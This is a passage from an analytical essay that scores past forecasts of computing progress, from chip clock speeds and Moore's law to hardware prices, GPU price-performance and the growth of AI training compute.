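Pat Gelsinger, another Intel executive, had already explained why 10 GHz would be difficult. In February 2001 he warned that if designers carried on as before, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports that one of his remedies was to put several processors on a chip, which Intel eventually did. Chips never became that hot, but this does not make his warning wrong, because it was conditional.

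Intel underestimated transistor counts in the same period. Its engineer John Crawford expected the first processor with a billion transistors in 2007, according to eWeek's *Intel Looks to 1 Billion-Transistor Chip*. Young's list includes a processor with 1.7 billion transistors in 2005.

Intel was committed to both adding transistors and raising clock speed, and had the same engineers, factories and money for each. It could keep adding transistors because there were still ways to make them smaller, but it could not keep raising the clock speed because planning could not stop low-voltage transistors from leaking current.

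Density, speed and power efficiency improved together as long as voltages fell in step with transistor size. Anyone who extended the speed trend after about 2003 also assumed, usually without saying so, that voltages would keep falling.

### The first exascale supercomputer

Supercomputer builders could partly avoid the limit on clock speed by using more processors. Their forecasts still ran into the limit on power.

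An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking based on a standard test with 64-bit numbers, the fastest machine first exceeded 10¹² FLOP/s in 1997 and 10¹⁵ in 2008. Extrapolating that growth rate gives a simple baseline forecast of 2019 for the first exascale machine.

The baseline forecast was that a supercomputer capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would enter the TOP500 ranking in 2019. The fastest machine in the ranking that year reached 0.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the forecast was almost seven times too high. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine in the ranking to pass the mark. It entered in May 2022, three years later than forecast, at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Two Chinese machines reportedly passed the mark in 2021, but their operators did not submit results.

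Early official dates for exascale computing (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) were more ambitious. A 2008 study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, examined whether it was possible by 2015 and identified power as the hardest obstacle. Around 2010 the US Department of Energy was aiming for 2018. The fastest machine in the ranking reached about a thirtieth of exascale speed (0.034 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) at the end of 2015 and about a seventh at the end of 2018.

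These dates were goals as much as forecasts, and builders could probably have reached exascale sooner by using far more electricity. The DARPA study assumed a limit of about 20 megawatts, and Frontier used 21. The early planners were almost right about how much power an exascale machine would use, but far too optimistic about how soon chips would be efficient enough to stay within that limit.

### Forecasts that Moore's law would end

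People have been forecasting the end of Moore's law for almost as long as it has existed. At an Intel event in 2007, Gelsinger reminded Moore that he had predicted the law's death "many, many years ago", according to a transcript of Moore and Gelsinger (2007). Some forecasters name a physical limit that chip makers will reach, while others predict only that progress will slow.

**Forecasts of a slowdown** have a mixed record. In 1975, Moore correctly predicted the new rate but expected it to start a few years later than it did. The roadmaps of the 1990s were too pessimistic. The 1994 edition assumed that the finest lines on a chip would shrink to 0.7 of their width every three years, but Kahng's slides show that this took only two. Over six years, the faster pace increases density eightfold instead of fourfold. Kahng remarked "so we have said before" when summarizing the 2001 edition, which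 again expected memory chips to return to the three-year pace.

A 1993 roadmap expected chips to have lines 100 nanometres wide in 2007, according to *Looking to the Future*. The 2007 edition gives 65 nanometres for memory chips that year, which allows more than twice the density. The 1993 forecast of power was far more accurate, at 200 watts per chip compared with 189 in the 2007 edition.

The 2005 edition forecast that transistor counts would double only every three years, for both processors and memory. For memory this was, if anything, optimistic. The edition forecast that a 64-gigabit chip would arrive after 2020. The largest memory chips in common use held one gigabit in 2005 and 16 gigabits in 2020, so capacity doubled every 3.75 years on average.

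For large processors, the same forecast was too pessimistic. Nvidia's biggest graphics chip had 302 million transistors in 2005, and its P100 had 15 billion in 2016. That is 50-fold growth, compared with 13-fold if the count had doubled every three years. Part of the difference arose because the P100 was almost twice as large, while the roadmap assumed a constant size. But the number of transistors per square millimetre still grew about 27-fold.

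Forecasts of a physical limit often identified the limit correctly but were misleading about what would follow. The 2001 roadmap said that most known chip technology would approach or reach its limits in 10 to 15 years. It listed the flat transistor, which the industry had used for decades, as a particular concern. In 2012 Intel began selling processors with transistors that stand up from the surface like fins, a design that Kahng had listed as a possible replacement. The flat transistor reached its limits roughly when forecast, but transistor counts kept rising because engineers had spent those years preparing another design.

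In 1975 Moore expected no basic problems until lines were about a micrometre wide. Chip makers passed that width around 1990 and kept making lines narrower. In 2003 he told an audience that no exponential lasts forever and that it was unclear how to progress below 30 nanometres, according to Internet News' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'*. In 2007 he expected the industry to reach a fairly fundamental limit in 10 to 15 years, but in 2022 the transistor count of the largest chips was still close to the trend of doubling every two years.

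By 2015, only a quarter of semiconductor business leaders in a survey cited by Laws believed that Moore's law would continue for the foreseeable future. Laws himself expected it to hold at least until 2020, because Intel, the industry's leading firm, planned to go from 14-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips. The forecast proved correct even though Intel's plan slipped by years, because other companies, whose chips came mostly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, kept transistor counts on trend.

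The final edition of the joint roadmap, dated 2015 and published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021, mainly because making them smaller would no longer be worth the expense. Companies would build upwards instead. Headlines that treated this forecast about transistor size as the end of Moore's law went too far. Manufacturers have kept raising density since 2021, partly by changing the shape and layout of transistors, but the gains have become smaller.

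Nvidia's chips show how transistor counts can keep rising while growth in density slows. The H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, and its successor Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion. That is 2.6 times as many in two years, faster than the doubling every two years of Moore's law. But Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100, and each piece has 104 billion transistors, only 30% more than the H100 and well below the Moore's law rate.

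## Forecasts of the price of computing hardware

Nvidia got most of Blackwell's extra transistors by using twice as much silicon, which costs roughly twice as much to make. A bigger chip gives buyers more performance per dollar only if its price rises proportionally less than its performance. Price forecasts therefore have to be judged separately from forecasts of transistor counts, and their accuracy has been much more erratic.

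### The cost of computation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of computation from clerks working by hand in 1850 to personal computers in 2006. Adjusted for inflation, the cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the decline coming after a break in the trend around 1944. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the estimates to 2022, using the prices of processors instead of whole computers and adding graphics chips.

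The table converts both sets of results into ordinary yearly percentages. The last column gives the log error of a hindcast that extended the previous period's rate for ten years. A negative number means that progress was slower than forecast.

| Hardware and period | Yearly fall in cost | Fall in ten years at that rate | Log error from extending the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1945–55 | 36% | 91-fold | +4.5 |
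| Computers, 1955–65 | 35% | 70-fold | −0.3 |
| Computers, 1965–75 | 30% | 38-fold | −0.6 |
| Computers, 1975–85 | 19% | 9-fold | −1.5 |
| Computers, 1985–95 | 52% | 1,690-fold | +5.3 |
| Computers, 1995–2006 | 46% | 440-fold | −1.4 |
| Processors, 2000–05 | 36% | 89-fold | – |
| Processors, 2005–15 | 19% | 8-fold | −2.4 |
| Processors, 2015–22 | 3% | 1.4-fold | −1.7 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–15 | 28% | 27-fold | – |
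| Graphics chips, 2015–22 | 17% | 7-fold | −1.4 |

The rates have to be converted before they can be compared, because both papers give logarithmic rates as percentages but use logarithms with different bases. The published figures are 61% a year for computers in 1995–2006 and 19% for processors in 2000–05, which makes the fall in prices seem to slow far more than it did. Prices actually fell by 46% and 36% a year.

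Most of the errors are not much larger than the typical ten-year errors of 0.9 to 1.5 that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for transistors and memory. The errors at the two upward breaks are far larger. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1985 would have expected computing to become 9 times cheaper in a decade, but it became almost 1,700 times cheaper.

Nordhaus could not explain why progress had been slow before then. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a plausible reason for the later acceleration. In the 1980s cheap microcomputers reached consumers and competition increased. The time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months.

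The price of computing also differs from the price of a computer. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest was for the disk drive, case, software and other parts, whose prices fell more slowly. This is one reason the US government's price index for personal computers fell only about 25% a year from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus found that computing power became about 44% cheaper each year from 1990 to 2002.

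### The slowdown since 2005

Coyle and Hampton write that the fall in the cost of computation did not slow until the mid-2010s. Processor performance did keep growing at its old pace until about 2015, but their own price estimates show an earlier slowdown, with processor costs falling 36% a year before 2005 and 19% a year in the following decade.

The average for 2015–22 covers large differences between kinds of work. The cost of running many whole-number tasks at once fell by 11% a year, while the cost of finishing a single floating-point task quickly rose by 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up the price of processors that are good at fast floating-point work. Shortages during the pandemic may have added to the rise, though the slowdown began before them.

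How fast computing as a whole got cheaper depends on how much of it moved to graphics chips. Coyle and Hampton had no figures for that share, so they assumed it was 1% in 2006. If it then grew by 10% a year, the average cost of computation fell by only 4% a year after 2015. If it grew by 30% a year, reaching half of all computing by 2022, the cost fell by 17% a year.

A forecaster in 2005 could hardly have known which kind of chip would matter. Extending the trend in processor costs to 2015 gave an 89-fold improvement, which was 11 times too high for processors but only about 3 times too high for graphics chips.

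### What $1,000 would buy

Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast when a cheap computer would match the human brain. Each forecast gives a speed, a price and a date, so readers can check it without deciding whether a computer of that speed would think like a person.

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec forecast that $10 million supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Moravec later recalled the personal computer price as $10,000. A book preface (Moravec 1998) gives the forecast's timing as forty years, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) gives it as about 2020 or 2030. Using the later price, which is ten times higher, would change the log error by 2.3.

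The supercomputer forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

In the 1998 paper, Moravec raised the target to 100 trillion instructions per second (100 million MIPS). He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach it in the 2020s. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and that $4,000 would buy 20,000 trillion in 2019.

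The verdict depends heavily on the machine chosen to test each forecast:

- **2009:** the graphics card and the four-processor chip described earlier, at 0.9 trillion and 8 billion operations per second.
- **2019:** $4,000 in 1999 dollars was worth about $6,100. That would buy a computer with four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, each with a peak of about 13 trillion operations per second in 32-bit and 108 trillion in 16-bit. The ordinary alternative is a chip with 32 processors running at 4 GHz.
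- **2025, for both of Moravec's forecasts:** $1,000 in 1998 dollars was worth about $2,000. That would buy a computer with one RTX 5080 card, with a peak of about 56 trillion operations per second in 32-bit and 225 trillion in 16-bit. The ordinary alternative is a chip with 16 processors running at 5 GHz.

The table's figures for 2019 and 2025 are based on the generous assumption that each ordinary processor completes four instructions per clock cycle. Errors are given in natural logs, so −2.3 means the forecast was ten times too high.

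| Forecast | Ordinary processors | Graphics card, 32-bit | Graphics card, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil for 2009: 10¹² for $1,000 | −4.8 | −0.1 | – |
| Kurzweil for 2019: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 | −10.6 | −5.9 | −3.8 |
| Moravec (1998) for the 2020s: 10¹⁴ for $1,000, tested in 2025 | −5.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Moravec (1988) for 2030: 10¹³ for $1,000, tested in 2025 | −3.4 | +1.7 | +3.1 |

Moravec's 1998 forecast was still about 300 times too high for ordinary processors in 2025, and no plausible improvement by 2029 will close that gap. The forecast had already come true for a graphics card doing 16-bit arithmetic.

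The 16-bit result is more useful for Moravec's purpose, because he wanted to know when AI researchers could afford enough computing, and many of them use graphics cards. His paper does support the stricter test, however. Moravec notes that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had special chips that handled chess moves like a 3-million-MIPS machine, while its general-purpose power was only 1,000 MIPS. A graphics card is likewise much faster at some kinds of work than others.

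No machine met Kurzweil's forecast for 2019, which was nearly 50 times too high even at 16-bit precision. According to the German trade magazine Computerwoche, a later version predicted 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020. An RTX 2080 Ti graphics card alone cost about that much and was about 90 times too slow.

The cause is Kurzweil's forecast growth rate. His forecasts for 2009 and 2019 together imply that computing per dollar would grow about 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling every ten months. In the fastest decade Nordhaus recorded, it grew about 1,700-fold. Kurzweil was therefore forecasting a faster decade than any on record, just after the trend had slowed.

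Moravec also saw signs of acceleration. Performance had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and apparently every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he thought the doubling time might shorten further. But his target was far lower than Kurzweil's, so his forecast did not depend on the acceleration continuing.

Grace (2015), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, reports that by 2009 Moravec thought progress had slowed. He put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS and expected computers to need another 20 or 30 years to match the brain. Reaching 100 million MIPS in that time would require computing power to double every 1.5 to 2.3 years. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier estimates. Coyle and Hampton's later figures suggest that Moravec was right about ordinary processors, although he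 dated the slowdown to 1990, in the middle of the decade in which Nordhaus found the fastest progress.

### Graphics chips and Huang's law

Estimates of how fast graphics chips get cheaper used to vary widely. When Epoch AI reviewed them in 2022, they ranged from about 5 to 15 years for a tenfold gain in speed per dollar. Its own study of 470 chips narrowed the range to 7.5 to 9 years, or a doubling every 2.2 to 2.7 years.

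The result for the 26 chips that researchers used for machine learning is much less certain. The doubling time for their speed per dollar could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years, or growth of 9-fold to 90-fold in a decade. Epoch AI could not rule out that these chips had improved at the same rate as the others. The chips that offered the most speed per dollar in any given month did improve more slowly, doubling every 2.5 to 3.5 years.

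*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. At 16-bit precision, speed grew by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%, so speed per dollar grew by 41%. At 32-bit precision, speed per dollar grew by 31% a year. These prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would add about three percentage points to each speed-per-dollar figure.

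Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with a later Epoch AI study, which found that speed per dollar grew 30% a year in both 32-bit and 16-bit formats. The two studies agree almost exactly on the 32-bit rate. For 16-bit, Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate gives 31-fold growth over ten years, compared with 14-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

Much of the 16-bit difference comes from how each study treats tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the tensor-core speed for every chip that has them, while Epoch AI analyses tensor cores separately. For chips made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed. This fairly reflects what buyers could get, because those chips ran 16-bit programs at that speed.

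The 41% annual growth in speed per dollar is a less reliable basis for a forecast because it includes gains from 16-bit circuits and tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that together these made the top chips about ten times as fast. Without that factor of ten, growth over the 18 years would have been about 24% a year. Nvidia may find other improvements of that size, but a forecaster who uses the 41% rate assumes that it will.

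The best-known claim about graphics chips is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The original claim was that graphics chips become 25 times as fast every five years, which means doubling every 13 months. Epoch AI found that the speed of the chips in its study doubled only every 2.3 years.

Nvidia's 2024 version claims a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on Blackwell. The gain has several parts:

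1. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the Blackwell figure is for 4-bit numbers. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so this accounts for a factor of 4.
2. The Blackwell figure assumes that at least half of the numbers in one set of data are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. This accounts for a factor of 2.
3. Blackwell has two large pieces of silicon where the P100 has one, which accounts for roughly another factor of 2.
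4. The remaining gain is about 66-fold, or 69% a year, and includes the introduction of tensor cores.

The 1,000-fold figure correctly describes the two peak speeds, and some AI programs can use 4-bit numbers. But chip makers have little room left to shorten numbers further, and the claim leaves out price. The original law, read as a price forecast in 2016, implied about 330 times as much computing per dollar by 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 with the GB300 gives 37 times as much, a log error of −2.2.

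### Market power

If Nvidia had kept its launch prices constant, speed per dollar would have grown by 62% a year instead of 41%. Over 18 years, the price rises compound to a factor of 12. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so some of the increase is probably due to market power.

The rest covers the higher cost of making newer chips, which contain more silicon and faster, more expensive memory. The share that goes to profit is hard to calculate because Nvidia does not usually publish official prices for its top chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips they studied out of their price analysis because they lacked data.

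At cost, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of the H100. This gap is a rough upper limit on the effect of Nvidia's profit, because part of it comes from differences in the chips' age and design.

Competition has lowered computing prices before. Coyle and Hampton found that the price of renting Amazon's computers in Britain, adjusted for performance, fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. Faster rival chips may have less effect on Nvidia's prices. AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic, but many AI programs rely on Nvidia's software, which makes switching expensive.

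### Why transistors stopped getting cheaper so quickly

Moravec recalled that a transistor cost about $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, a 100-fold fall each decade. Prices could fall this fast because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto a wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips, without spending much more on each wafer. The cost of a working transistor is

cost of processing a wafer / number of working transistors on it

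Suppose a new manufacturing process doubles the number of transistors per wafer and makes each wafer 20% more expensive. The cost per transistor then falls by 40%. If the number of transistors instead rises by 50% and the wafer costs 40% more, the cost per transistor falls by about 7%.

Newer processes have moved towards the second case. Printing finer lines takes more steps or much more expensive machines, so wafers cost more. Density has also grown more slowly, partly because the memory cells built into processors have almost stopped shrinking.

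Prices of finished chips fit this explanation but do not prove it. Intel's Itanium 2 had about 140,000 transistors per dollar in 2004, and Nvidia's H100 had about 2.7 million in 2023. That is a 19-fold gain in 19 years, whereas the gain at the pace Moravec described would have been more than 6,000-fold. But both prices include profit, and the H100's also includes its separate memory chips, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen faster than the price.

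Manufacturers have also found ways to save money without shrinking transistors. Defects ruin a smaller share of small pieces of silicon than of large ones, so joining two pieces can be cheaper than making one huge chip. Nvidia also builds in spare processing units, so it can switch off faulty ones and sell chips that it would otherwise throw away. The full H100 design has 18,432 of the basic 32-bit units, but Nvidia sells versions with 16,896 or 14,592.

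The cost of a process also falls as the factory pays off its machines and makes fewer faulty chips, so a comparison made in the first year of a new process will make it look more expensive than it will be later. The evidence supports a forecast that transistors will keep getting cheaper, but much more slowly than in the twentieth century.

### Memory prices and rents

The fall in memory prices has slowed even more than the fall in the price of computing. Extending the old DRAM trend gave a forecast of a 90-fold fall in ten years, with a basic 95% range of 4- to 1,960-fold. A gigabyte of memory for a personal computer cost about $20 in 2010 and $3 to $4 in 2020, roughly a sixfold fall. This was near the low end of the range, and the 2020 price was about 15 times the central forecast (a log error of 2.7).

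Prices then rose steeply in late 2025 and early 2026, as AI data centres bought more memory and manufacturers moved production to the kind that AI chips use. By early 2026 a gigabyte cost more at retail than it had ten years before. A ten-year forecast made in 2016 from the old trend would have been wrong even with the wider range, in which the smallest fall was 1.4-fold.

Memory has also become a weak point in the price-performance of AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory in Nvidia's data-centre chips per dollar of chip price grew by only 9% a year, or 2.4-fold in a decade, while memory speed per dollar grew by 8% a year. The figures for peak speed therefore greatly overstate the gain per dollar for programs that spend most of their time waiting for data.

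Amazon cut its rental rates for H100 AI chips by more than 40% in June 2025, but H100 rents rose by 35% during 2026, according to the Andreessen Horowitz figures given earlier. A forecast that rents would fall by 24% in a year, in line with the long-run trend in price-performance, would have been too low by a factor of 1.8.

A technical slowdown cannot explain this rise, because the H100 did not change during the year. The most likely cause is that demand grew faster than supply. Nvidia's market power has a less direct effect, because many companies compete to rent out their H100s, but it can keep demand for old chips high by making new ones expensive.

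How a forecaster should use a price rise depends on its cause. The random-walk rule assumes that every shock is permanent, so it suits a technical slowdown better than a shortage, which ends when manufacturers build more factories or buyers cut back. If the shortage ends, a forecast of memory prices or rents that starts from the 2026 level will probably be too high. A forecaster who starts from the 2024 level is assuming that the shortage will end.

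## Forecasts of the compute and money used to train AI

Forecasts of training compute depend on both hardware prices and how much developers will spend. A forecast that extended the first widely cited trend would have been wrong by a factor of tens of thousands within eight years.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

That trend comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". It compares the compute used to produce well-known AI results since 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program, set off the boom in deep learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program DeepMind announced in October 2017, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which amounts to a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

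The longest fair test spans the period from AlphaGo Zero to xAI's Grok 4, which was still the largest known training run in September 2026, according to Epoch AI.

1. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, so the total is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, almost 93 months later. That is time for 27.3 doublings, or growth of about 160 million-fold.
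3. The trend therefore gives 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP for July 2025.
4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The extended trend is about 50,000 times too high, a miss of 4.7 orders of magnitude.

OpenAI thought the trend might continue for "several more years", but it made no ten-year forecast and warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a congressional hearing in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years." Carey quotes the remark and calls it a bold prediction. If the trend had continued, it would have reached 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2023. The largest known model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so Brockman's forecast was more than 8,000 times too high.

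How far the forecast missed depends on its starting point. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less than Carey's figure, probably because the lower figure seems to leave out simulated games of Go, which used most of the program's compute. Even if the forecast line starts from Epoch's figure, the most lenient choice, it overshoots Grok 4 by a factor of about 200, or 2.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4.7.

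OpenAI's description of past growth was sound, however. Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, took about 14,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, which is a doubling every 3.5 months even without counting Go-playing systems. Growth then slowed to a doubling every 6.5 months from GNMT to Grok 4.

Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around 2018. Its tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments used little of the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly just by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to pay for and build.

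### What other trends would have predicted

OpenAI's trend was one of several a forecaster could have chosen. Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, the record barely doubled in more than two and a half years. Epoch AI also calculated the growth rates visible by June 2020 in two larger sets of models, "notable" and "frontier". Notable models were highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on some test. Frontier models were among the ten largest when they came out.

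The table extends each trend to July 2025, when the actual figure was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Trend | Starting point | Forecast in FLOP | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2012: doubling every two years | AlexNet, 2012 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.1 too low |
| 2012–2017: doubling every 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 4.7 too high |
| 2017–2020: doubling every 2.75 years | GPT-3, 2020 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 too low |
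| 2010–2020, notable models: 3.2-fold a year | GPT-3, 2020 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 too low |
| 2010–2020, frontier models: 6.9-fold a year | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 too high |

The two best forecasts used ten years of data on many models. Those in the second and third rows used trends that ended or started at AlphaGo Zero, an outlier that made growth look too fast before 2017 and too slow afterwards. But even a long record doesn't keep a forecast accurate when the trend itself changes. The worst forecast extended the pre-2012 trend, which covered half a century.

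Epoch AI has also shown that if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3, the result is nearly right for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. This is weaker evidence than the last two rows, because Epoch estimated the growth rate from data that already included both models.

### How well anyone knows the outcome

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute, so the "actual" figures are estimates too. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first counts the operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved, which is typically 30% to 50% in large runs. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for example, took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹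 FLOP.

If developers disclose neither kind of detail, Epoch AI can infer compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI gives its most confident estimates a margin of a factor of 3 either way, and its most speculative ones a factor of 31.

Estimates also change. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in an older list to 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the current one, more than three times as much. The estimate for Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶. Revisions of this size hardly affect conclusions about OpenAI's trend, but they can hide the difference between fourfold and fivefold growth over several years.

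Estimates of training compute are most uncertain for the newest models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That would be roughly on Epoch AI's long-run trend, but the guess is based on how much computing power Anthropic had, not on details of the training run.

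### Forecasts that the money or the chips would run out

Carey argued in July 2018 that tenfold annual growth in training compute would soon become unaffordable. Hardware was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from the roughly $10 million spent on AlphaGo Zero, a technology company that put its whole research budget of about $20 billion into one experiment could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain it for five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Special-purpose chips might add another three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years.

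Carey described these dates as upper limits and said the trend might end sooner, which it did. Money was not the reason, since developers fell behind the trend long before they reached the limit of what they could afford. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for CSET with cloud prices. A petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on Google's chips running at full speed. At that price, the model that the trend implied for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. On the same trend, the cost would have passed that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

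They also considered the supply of chips, estimating that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed all of those chips for three years. They admitted the estimate was rough, but when a quantity doubles every 3.4 months, even a tenfold error in the number of chips moves the date at which the trend would need them all by less than a year. Finally, they worried about coordinating the chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so thousands of chips had to exchange results constantly, and some experts doubted that developers could spread the work much further.

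Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might have broken already. GPT-3 had used 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on their version of the trend line. They also correctly expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. They estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-4 took about half that, although nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain how many parameters it has.

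Their advice has held up less well. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised systems than on larger training runs, and they urged governments to invest in talent rather than try to outspend rivals on computing. Between Google's PaLM in April 2022 and Grok 4, the largest known training run grew 200-fold, or about fivefold a year, even at half the old rate of growth. Readers who took "this trend cannot last" to mean that training runs would no longer grow quickly would have failed to anticipate most of the AI build-out.

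### How long fivefold growth can last

Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year since 2020 has a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether such growth could continue to 2030. It considered four constraints and made a central estimate of the largest training run that each would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electrical power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
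| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

Epoch AI found that power was the tightest constraint and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible. Developers would reach that size by the end of 2030 if training compute grew threefold a year, and would reach the power limit in early 2029 if it grew fivefold. The forecast is not yet due, and because it concerns what would be possible, a smaller run in 2030 would not by itself prove it wrong.

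Limits on training time may matter sooner. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Training time has risen about 1.4-fold a year, and on current trends it will reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because newer chips and methods overtake them. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

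The leading AI companies might not be able to buy enough chips to keep increasing training compute at the present rate. They have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, as Epoch AI explains, and they cannot increase that share for ever. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, training compute would grow about 100-fold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at the present rate. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building it much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

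Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, growth in training compute will depend mostly on better hardware. Epoch AI expected each doubling to then take well over the 20 months that was usual before deep learning.

Developers may also decide that bigger runs are not worth the money, a possibility that none of the four constraints in the 2024 study covers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and that an Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Its successor, GPT-5, did not continue the pattern of each generation using roughly 100 times as much compute as the last.

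### Cotra's forecast as a product of factors

Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive breaks growth into parts, so readers can see which part went wrong. The effective compute of the largest training run in a given year is

dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress

Cotra forecast each factor separately and compared the product with the compute that transformative AI might need. She based her estimates of that amount on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, so the model became known as "Bio Anchors". Its central forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the date from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

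Nobody can score the date yet, but the factors are another matter.

| Factor | Cotra's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | About $950 million for Grok 4, at rental prices |
| FLOP per dollar | 32% growth a year | 32% to 49% a year |
| Algorithmic progress | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |

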